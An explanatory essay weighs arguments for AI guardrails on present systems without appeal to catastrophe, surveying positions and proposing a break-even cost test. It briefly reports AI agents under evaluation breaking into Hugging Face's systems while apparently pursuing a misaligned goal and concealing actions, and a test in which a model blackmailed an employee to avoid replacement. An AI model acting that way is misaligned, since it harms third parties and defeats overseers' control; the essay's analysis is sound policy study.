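# Justifying safety guardrails on present-day AI without assuming catastrophe

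## What guardrails, near-term harms and catastrophic risks are

AI guardrails are measures that limit what an AI system does or how people use it. They range from a chatbot's trained refusal to explain bomb-making to a law requiring companies to report accidents. Many of the best-known arguments for them appeal to a future catastrophe, in which an advanced system, or people using one, could kill much of humanity or permanently end human control. Some people think such a catastrophe is very unlikely, and others think nobody can estimate its probability well enough to base policy on it. Does someone who gives no weight to an AI catastrophe still have reason to want guardrails on today's systems?

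In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) point to finance as a precedent. In the 1990s US regulators fined many banks and broker-dealers for failing in their duties to clients. Over the next few decades lawmakers added disclosure and consumer-protection rules, and firms set up compliance departments to catch harms they should have foreseen. Dhar and Sedoc expect AI companies to develop similarly. Lawmakers could justify the financial rules without predicting a civilisation-ending catastrophe, but this shows only that such an argument is possible. Whether it succeeds for AI depends on how much harm AI does and how well the guardrails work.

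### Where guardrails sit

Some guardrails are trained into the model. Developers show a model's answers to human raters and adjust the model so that it produces more of the answers the raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters prefer a refusal when a user asks how to build a bomb, the model learns to refuse. Developers then write prompts that try to trick the model into complying and train it to refuse those too, which is called adversarial training.

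Filters are separate programs that check what a user types before it reaches the model, or what the model produces before it reaches the user. For example, a filter on an image generator might block a nude picture of a real person after the model has made it.

Product rules, such as a minimum age, govern who may use a service and for what. For AI companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, Dhar and Sedoc suggest age verification, limits on the simulated relationship, and a way to detect when a user is at risk.

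AI agents need another kind of guardrail because they can run code, edit files and use websites. An operator can set permissions that let an agent read a company's records but require it to ask before deleting one. An operator can also isolate the agent in a "sandbox", a closed environment from which it cannot post to the internet or alter other files. Isolation makes the agent less useful, since it cannot book a flight without internet access.

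Finally, some guardrails are legal duties. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys several. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. South Korea has a law on "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. Given these laws, Dhar and Sedoc overstate when they write that leading AI firms have no compliance departments because they have no regulations to comply with. In October 2026, however, the US Congress was still only considering the bills on children and chatbots that they mention.

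Some legal duties are more restrictive than others. Incident reporting is a process measure, a rule that produces information without restricting what a system may do. A ban on companion apps for children would be a substantive measure because it restricts who may use the system. Process measures are usually easier to defend when evidence is limited because they take less away from users.

The position of a guardrail also determines who can remove it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls the model, the filters and the product rules, and can layer them so that one catches what another misses. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it. A case for guardrails on a hosted chatbot therefore does not automatically apply to a model that people run on their own machines.

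### Three classes of risk

Near-term harm is harm that present systems have already caused, or could cause with abilities they have already shown. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Chatbots invent facts and give misleading advice. The category is defined by evidence, not severity, so a death counts as near-term harm if a present system caused it. Bengio and colleagues find that the criminal uses are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harms are.

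Severe misuse is the use of AI to cause large but bounded harm, such as through a major cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyber operations, but most of the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests of what models can do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains hard to assess how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would stop a novice even with a model's help.

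Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation, including human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Researchers can't count past cases, so they rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Informed people interpret that evidence very differently.

Someone who thinks human extinction by AI is a fantasy can still worry about near-term harms, such as an attack on a hospital network. People often conflate the two kinds of risk in public debate, which makes the case for guardrails seem to depend more on catastrophe than it does.

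### Where the borders are disputed

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause rather than by size of harm, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This groups a romance scam with a biological weapon, and a chatbot's invented fact with a total loss of control. By "systemic risks" they mean effects of widespread use, such as changes in the labour market, whereas the EU AI Act uses the term for "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models.

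The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It gives two reasons: rigorous analysis is most useful where scientific understanding is thinnest, and other bodies were assessing the broader concerns. Both reasons are sensible, but the best-known international review of AI safety now leaves out harms such as bias and loss of privacy, which need no forecast about future systems. The emerging risks it covers are not all catastrophic, or even in the future. They include fraud, unreliable answers and dependence on companion apps, and the report describes some of the risks as "already materialising".

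Companies focus on a narrower range of risks. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risks as their models improve. Most of these frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Bengio and colleagues note that non-consensual intimate imagery and unlawful surveillance receive less emphasis. But the chip maker Nvidia lists unlawful discrimination at scale, and the developer Cohere lists child sexual exploitation.

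A more basic dispute concerns what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two conceptions. On the broad one, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the narrow one, the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked but work and speak as if the narrow one were true, treating bias or misinformation as outside their field.

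They argue for the broad conception of safety partly because near-term harms and catastrophic risks are continuous. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. Some of the catastrophes that researchers describe, such as the permanent loss of democratic control, are "scaled up" versions of harms that others already study. Researchers can also test a method far more easily on systems that exist. And if "safety" refers only to distant disasters, companies can claim to be committed to it while resisting effective rules on their current products.

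One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority. If it reduces harm more than the alternatives do, which they doubt, a field that judges projects on their merits will still put it first. This reply holds if people can compare the merits of very different projects reasonably well. But counting fraud victims is much easier than estimating the value of preventing an event that has never happened, so a field that rewards measurable results could drift towards countable harms even if the others mattered more. The continuity argument is also limited, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

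The broad conception is useful because an age check on a companion app and a filter for questions about dangerous pathogens can then be judged by the same test, which is how much harm each prevents and what drawbacks it has. Each can be justified without relying on the case for the other.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to separate near-term harms from catastrophic risks in practice. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, assessed the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that three conditions had occurred together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

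Whether the Hugging Face incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The Panel uses the term for any case where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues use it more strictly, for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Writing some months before the breach, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. The incident does not meet their definition, because humans halted it, but it fits the Panel's much better.

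The Panel distinguished what had happened from what might follow. Its immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. A sceptic about catastrophe can fully accept the immediate lesson, because a break-in at another company's systems is a near-term harm and reason enough to isolate agents properly during tests.

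### The scale of use

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026), after gaining 350 million within a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). These are the companies' own counts, and they shouldn't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both services.

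At this scale, a rare harm affects many people. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each week. A service with 10,000 users would have about one case every two years, and its operators might never notice a pattern. A service with 1.2 billion users would have 1,200 cases a week, or more than 60,000 a year. Testing before release would probably miss the problem, because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000.

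The number of users makes the question of guardrails important but does not settle it. Among 1.2 billion people, many will suffer a crisis in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot, so a large number of distressed users does not show that the chatbot caused their distress. Guardrail errors also affect more people at this scale. A filter that wrongly blocks a legitimate request from one user in a thousand each week would frustrate 1.2 million people.

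### The parts of a justification

A justification for a guardrail has to start with how many people suffer the harm it addresses and how badly. Suppose the maker of a companion app wants to detect users in crisis and direct them to a helpline. The harm might be self-harm or suicide among users. A handful of cases shows that this harm occurs, but not how often.

The attributable share is the fraction of bad outcomes among users or victims that would not have happened without the AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of companion-app users show increased loneliness. But lonely people may be more likely to download such an app, so some of that loneliness could have come before it. For misuse, the corresponding idea is marginal risk, the harm AI adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines make possible.

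Even when AI causes a serious harm, a given guardrail may do little to prevent it. The detector may miss indirect language, and some users will move to an app that doesn't have one.

Guardrails take engineers' time, but they usually burden users more. A detector can interrupt someone who is writing a sad story, and an age check can require an adult to hand over identity documents. Guardrails can also cause over-refusal, which means refusing or deflecting a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A guardrail is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs these burdens.

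All of these quantities are uncertain, and better research will not remove the uncertainty before decisions are due. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

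## Positions from dismissal to the expectation of catastrophe

People disagree about the evidence dilemma partly because they expect different things from AI. At least five positions have serious defenders, and the defenders of each accept some guardrails, though public debate tends to sort people into those who fear extinction and those who don't.

| Position | Premise it disputes | Guardrails it accepts |
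|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | AI adds enough new risk to need new kinds of rules | Existing law, and narrow safeguards against documented harms |
| Present harms first | Extinction deserves to be a global priority | Rules on deployment, transparency and manipulation |
| AI as normal technology | Keeping control of AI requires drastic intervention | Transparency, audits and stronger defences across society |
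| Pluralism | People must agree on the main risk before they can act together | Measures that reduce several risks at once |
| Expectation of catastrophe | Developers will be able to control systems more capable than people | Oversight of advanced development, up to an international halt |

### Dismissal

Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) argues that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only where AI creates a marginal, or additional, risk. He recalls that many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and says companies have since run far more powerful models for years with minimal effect on security threats. Commentators also warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had seen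 no meaningful example. He concludes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe".

Casado wants AI to remain subject to the law. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* proposes applying criminal, civil-rights, consumer-protection and antitrust law to people and companies that use AI to break it, and giving enforcement agencies the resources they need. It would add new laws only where existing ones fall short and evidence shows a marginal risk.

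"Marginal risk" usually means added harm, but Casado uses the term more narrowly, for a new class of risk that forces a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms did. Suppose AI lets criminals defraud twice as many people with an old trick. The added harm would be large, but the class of risk is old, so lawmakers would have no reason to act under Casado's test.

The two failed alarms Casado cites are good reason to doubt the people who raised them, but they are weak evidence about harms for which there is little systematic data, such as criminal uses of AI. Whether lawmakers should wait for such data is a separate dispute. Casado was also describing the systems of 2024, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 look more like a new class of threat than anything he discussed.

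A milder version of this position comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, and Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns them against "moral panic". Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, chatbot bans for minors, warning labels and regulated time limits, but also writes that recent child suicides, shootings and cases of radicalisation show a clear need for effective regulation.

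Ambrose proposes, among other measures, a "child flag". Congress would require phones and computers to let parents mark an account as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. This is a substantive measure that can be justified without a forecast about future AI. Its weakness is that parents must choose to use it, so it doesn't protect children with inattentive parents. A universal age check would protect those children too, but adults would have to give up more personal data.

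### Present harms first

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Four researchers from Montreal universities and Google, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, soon objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws and researchers have limited time, and that concern about extinction can take up more than its share of both because extinction is so severe in theory. Making it a priority may therefore weaken action on surveillance, biased decisions and manipulation, whereas in their view working on those harms does not make extinction more likely.

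They also think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. When one species has wiped out another, it did so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. To do without people, a system would need a fully automated economy, from mining to chip factories, and each step towards one would give people a visible "checkpoint" at which to intervene.

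Richards and colleagues still want regulation against inappropriate deployment, rules on transparency and research on detecting manipulation. They give the open release of models as an example of a real conflict between the two agendas. Restricting it makes sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous AI from escaping control, but could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that sixty years of research have produced neither strategic misalignment nor recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, while job losses and concentrated power are already here. Later evidence counts against the first half of that claim. Within a year, the UN's scientific panel had identified a misaligned goal as one of the conditions behind the Hugging Face breach. The second half does not depend on the first, since someone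 can want action on present harms without denying that worse ones are possible.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the idea of a rogue AI contains a contradiction. Such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to handle any real situation, yet too unreflective to notice that following its instructions literally had become absurd. In their view, the models' general intelligence proved limited both in the Hugging Face breach and in a test where an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced, because the models continued with a plan without checking whether it still made sense.

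The danger remains even if this diagnosis is right. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents rebelled or merely failed to reflect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, had already answered a similar argument in 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that a system's capabilities matter and that whether it has "true" intelligence is a distraction. The supposed contradiction also assumes that skill and good judgement about goals develop together, yet capable people sometimes pursue terrible plans after careful reflection.

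Bengio also rejects the argument from limited attention, noting that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change because it might distract from child labour. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, similarly argues that people can care about both kinds of risk. These replies show that caring about both is possible, but whether extinction talk has drawbacks is an empirical question they don't settle.

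### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

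Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
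|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi corrected the p-values because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and some would probably have looked significant by luck. Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only the first is statistically significant, so concern about immediate harms rose if it changed at all.

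The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Study 3 did not reproduce it with a larger sample, although half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on the five-point scale. Participants in Study 3 still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

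This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislature that spends a month on one bill cannot spend that month on another, whereas a participant can raise one rating without lowering another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, draws the same distinction and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. Richards and colleagues worried about those effects as well as about public opinion.

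Published research is one indication of institutions' positions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 2,182 safety papers and counted 28 of them (1.3%) as research on catastrophic risk. Of those 28, fourteen dealt with scheming and deception, eleven with tests for dangerous capabilities, two with controlling untrusted systems and one with biological risk. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or alignment training.

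The count probably understates researchers' interest in catastrophic risk. Each paper went into one category, so a study of a model's internals counted as interpretability even if fear of losing control of AI had motivated it. Conference proceedings also leave out company reports and online forums, where much of the work on this risk appears.

In 2020 only 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted were about safety. By 2025 the share had reached 6.4%, while ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety did not simply displace ethics. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

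Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Part of this gap exists because their definition of safety places most work on bias under ethics. But they adopted that definition because companies' safety frameworks use it, and those frameworks determine which risks trigger action. If safety researchers are neglecting present harms, their attention seems to be going more to technical work on models than to studies of extinction.

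In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained pressure on governments. Their study of how to mobilise the public included testing messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, even campaigners who fear catastrophe have a tactical reason to talk about present harms.

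### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and people adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

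This argument does little to rule out misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A criminal can use a new tool the same day, even if a company needs years to reorganise around it. To deal with misuse, they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread through the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and installed fixes faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

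The alternative is nonproliferation, keeping dangerous capabilities from most people. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it brittle because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. To enforce it, a government would have to restrict the release of open models and perhaps require licenses for new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them.

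Many guardrails pass this test easily. Kapoor and Narayanan regard testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They also say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan place their view on a chart with two axes. The first is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The second is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations. Many AI chief executives, who expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks, score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. People who want to protect existing institutions from disruption score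 low on the first and high on the second.

Kapoor and colleagues rate themselves high on both. For example, they accept that clinical trials will limit the benefits of AI-designed drugs, and then ask how to make trials faster. The chart is less useful for misuse, where an attacker avoids most of the bottlenecks.

Their position has also changed. In their 2025 essay, they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves very suddenly. By late 2026, they took the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to make measuring it a research priority.

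*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and shows little about the technology, since a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and they compare it to an asteroid whose path better measurements will settle. The critique argues that the risk from AI looks more like the risk of nuclear war, which no single measurement can resolve, because it depends on many future decisions about how to build and use AI.

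The critique also questions some of their predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but the critique cites a projection that models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Another critique, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for a gradual path to systems that can replace people in much of their work.

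Neither critique undermines the case for resilience, and according to the first, the policy could survive its objections. The harder problem is who will pay, because resilience spares AI companies but requires schools, hospitals and small agencies to strengthen their defences, often with public money. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of organising this kind of work. A hospital that cannot yet defend itself would benefit from a guardrail that delayed attackers by even a few months.

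### Pluralism

Pluralists want people with different fears to work on safety together. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn that tying AI safety to human extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general. The last risk matters most for near-term guardrails, because someone who associates "AI safety" with doomsday may oppose a crisis detector on a companion app that they would otherwise have welcomed.

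To show how broad the field already is, they reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 and sorted the risks in them into eight types. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail when data are corrupted or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers on extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, like Silva and Oduro, found that catastrophe takes up little of the published literature. The two counts describe the rest differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers containing words such as "robust", so they found much research on unreliable data. Silva and Oduro put such work in a separate category. How broad safety research looks therefore depends heavily on the definition, but both counts contradict the idea that its main subject is extinction.

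In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue for a legal version of pluralism, in which near and distant risks call for the same oversight. Their example is red-teaming, which can reveal whether a model produces toxic text, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Making companies liable for harm could likewise encourage them to test carefully for many kinds of failure.

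The examples are persuasive, but the general claim goes too far. Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that addressing one risk will impede work on another, yet the open-release restrictions that Richards and colleagues describe could do that. Tokson and colleagues also suggest that acknowledging catastrophic risk can settle doubts about whether regulation is appropriate. It can't settle them for someone who gives catastrophe no weight, because near-term benefits alone would then have to justify the measure.

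In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) offer a more modest basis for cooperation, the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same decision for different reasons and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. A consumer advocate might support incident reporting to count victims of fraud, while a researcher who fears loss of control might support it to get early warning of agents that evade their restrictions. A legislature can act without either persuading the other. In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they add that the real disagreements do not divide neatly into near-term and long-term camps.

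Such agreements can break down over details. To write the reporting law, legislators must decide who has to report and what counts as an incident. The researcher may want to cover only the largest models, since those are the most likely to escape control. The consumer advocate will object that a small, cheap model can run a harmful companion app. The coalition can pass a broad reporting duty that serves both aims, or its members may find that they wanted different laws.

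### The expectation of catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most pessimistic position. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals result, and that a system far more capable than people would pursue goals nobody chose and kill everyone in the process. They therefore want an international halt to developing such systems. Richards and colleagues had challenged people who believe in the risk to explain why they don't simply stop AI research, and Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree that the belief implies stopping.

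Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires great confidence that someone will build a superhuman system, that training will give it dangerous goals, that developers will fail to notice or correct this in time, and that nobody will be able to stop it afterwards. The checkpoint argument challenges the last two claims. They can reply that the system might conceal its goals until the checkpoints had passed, but observations of present systems can neither confirm nor rule this out. Even if they are right, their argument gives little support to ordinary guardrails. A filter that blocks sexual deepfakes would not stop a superintelligence, so it needs a different justification.

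Bengio argues more moderately that nobody knows how to ensure that a system more intelligent than people behaves as intended, and that laws and treaties can take years to prepare. He does not claim that catastrophe is likely, but given the stakes, he wants strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God, because an infinite loss outweighs every other consideration. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. Nor do the losses need to be infinite for the argument to hold, because many lesser disasters would also be unacceptable.

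Bengio supports guardrails that include regulation based on broad principles, independent tests of what models can do, company boards with public representatives and several layers of defence. In 2024 he thought releasing models openly probably did more good than harm for safety, but that elected governments should decide when this changes.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it summarises researchers' intuitions about something without precedent. Bengio agrees that policy cannot be based on such polls alone. Even an accurate figure would not show which measures work. Requiring a licence for advanced models could be enormously valuable if it cut the risk from 5% to 4%, but it might achieve very little if competitors abroad could build the same models within months.

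Bengio thinks that people worried about short-term and long-term risks should unite, because both want public oversight of AI. That alliance looks realistic for independent testing, since tests for long-term risks can also expose an agent that breaks into other companies' systems today. It is harder to sustain for treaties or controls on future systems, because a sceptic of long-term risks would bear the burdens now and see few of the benefits.

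## Weighing a guardrail's cost against the harm it prevents

One inequality compares the near-term harm that a guardrail prevents with what the guardrail costs:

N × h × a × e × V > C

N is the number of people who use a system, and h is the share of them who suffer a particular bad outcome in a year, whatever its cause. Multiplying N by h gives the number of bad outcomes a year, and multiplying that by the attributable share, a, gives the number that the AI system caused. The guardrail prevents a fraction e of these, and V is the value in money of avoiding one. The total yearly cost, C, covers engineers' time, the burdens on users and any good the system would have done without the guardrail, which for a chatbot could include talking someone out of suicide.

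The inequality has no term for catastrophe, so a guardrail can satisfy it without the argument Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must act against the risk of extinction even though its probability is unknown.

The attributable share is usually the hardest quantity to find. A company knows how many users it has, and public health statistics can give a rough value for h. But a depends on what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. It therefore helps to divide both sides by everything except a:

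a > C / (N × h × e × V)

The right-hand side is the break-even share, a*. The guardrail is worth its cost if the AI system causes more than this share of the bad outcomes. A regulator who can't measure the actual share, a, may still be able to judge whether it is likely to exceed a*. A low a* makes a guardrail easier to justify, but it isn't evidence that the system causes any harm.

US regulators call this kind of reasoning break-even analysis. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it when agencies cannot put a number on a rule's benefits. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation's main estimates put the costs at $546 million to $620 million and the measurable benefits at no more than $396 million. The department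 went ahead because of benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. It did no formal break-even analysis, in which officials would have asked whether the unpriced benefits were worth at least $150 million, the smallest gap between the cost and benefit estimates.

The UK government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) instead estimates the share of all online harms that the Online Safety Act would have to prevent to cover its cost to business and government. That share is 1.3%, down from 2.1% in an earlier estimate. According to the government's *Online Safety act enactment impact assessment*, the benefits would be 2.3 times the cost if harm fell by 3%, and 3.8 times if it fell by 5%. These figures leave out some benefits, such as more effective law enforcement. They also leave out the burden on users whose lawful posts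 platforms remove, because they count only costs to business and government.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year. That makes 10,000 deaths a year, most or all of which might have happened without the chatbot. Let V be $10 million. A government is considering three measures: a crisis-response feature that detects users at risk and offers them a helpline, an age check that keeps out minors, and a ban on the chatbot.

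| Measure | Fraction prevented (e) | Yearly cost (C) | Break-even share (a*) | Attributable deaths at break-even | Deaths prevented at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-response feature | 0.2 | $70 million | 0.35% | 35 | 7 |
| Age check | 0.2 | $2 billion | 10% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ban | 1 | $20 billion | 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

For the crisis feature, N × h × e × V is 10,000 deaths × 0.2 × $10 million, or $20 billion. Dividing the feature's $70 million cost by $20 billion gives 0.35%, the share of those deaths the chatbot would have to cause for the feature to break even. That is 35 deaths a year, of which the feature would prevent seven, worth $70 million at $10 million each.

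If researchers concluded that the chatbot caused between 1% and 5% of the deaths, the crisis feature would be worth having even at 1%, but the ban would not be worth having even at 5%. Chatbots could therefore cause some suicides, and a ban could still be an overreaction.

A measure can pass the test and still be worse than a cheaper alternative. If the attributable share is 22%, a ban would prevent 2,200 deaths, worth $22 billion, at a cost of $20 billion, for a net benefit of $2 billion. The crisis feature would prevent only 440 deaths but cost $70 million, for a net benefit of $4.33 billion. To beat the feature, the ban must prevent enough additional deaths to cover its extra cost of $19.93 billion. This raises its break-even share from 20% to 24.9%. Regulators should therefore compare a measure with the best available alternative as well as with doing nothing.

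The three measures cost 70 cents, $20 and $200 per user per year. If a cost rises in proportion to the number of users, as the trouble of proving one's age does, the number of users doesn't affect the break-even share. An age check costing $20 per user needs an attributable share of 10% to break even, whether the service has a million users or a billion. A larger user base helps justify a guardrail only where costs are largely fixed, such as the cost of building a detector. If the crisis feature still cost $70 million on a service with a million users, its break-even share would be 35%.

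For misuse, the calculation has to start from victims or attacks instead of users. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks with a similar chain of multiplications, using the success rate of only the additional attacks that AI makes possible. For a model released with safety filters, it estimates $7.9 billion of additional harm if the baseline is $100 billion a year, and $78.7 billion if the baseline is $1 trillion. Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the estimate.

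### The value of avoiding a death

The $10 million in the example is close to what US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. Agencies derive this value from what people pay to reduce small risks. Sunstein gives the example of people who would pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. A group of 100,000 such people would pay $9 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

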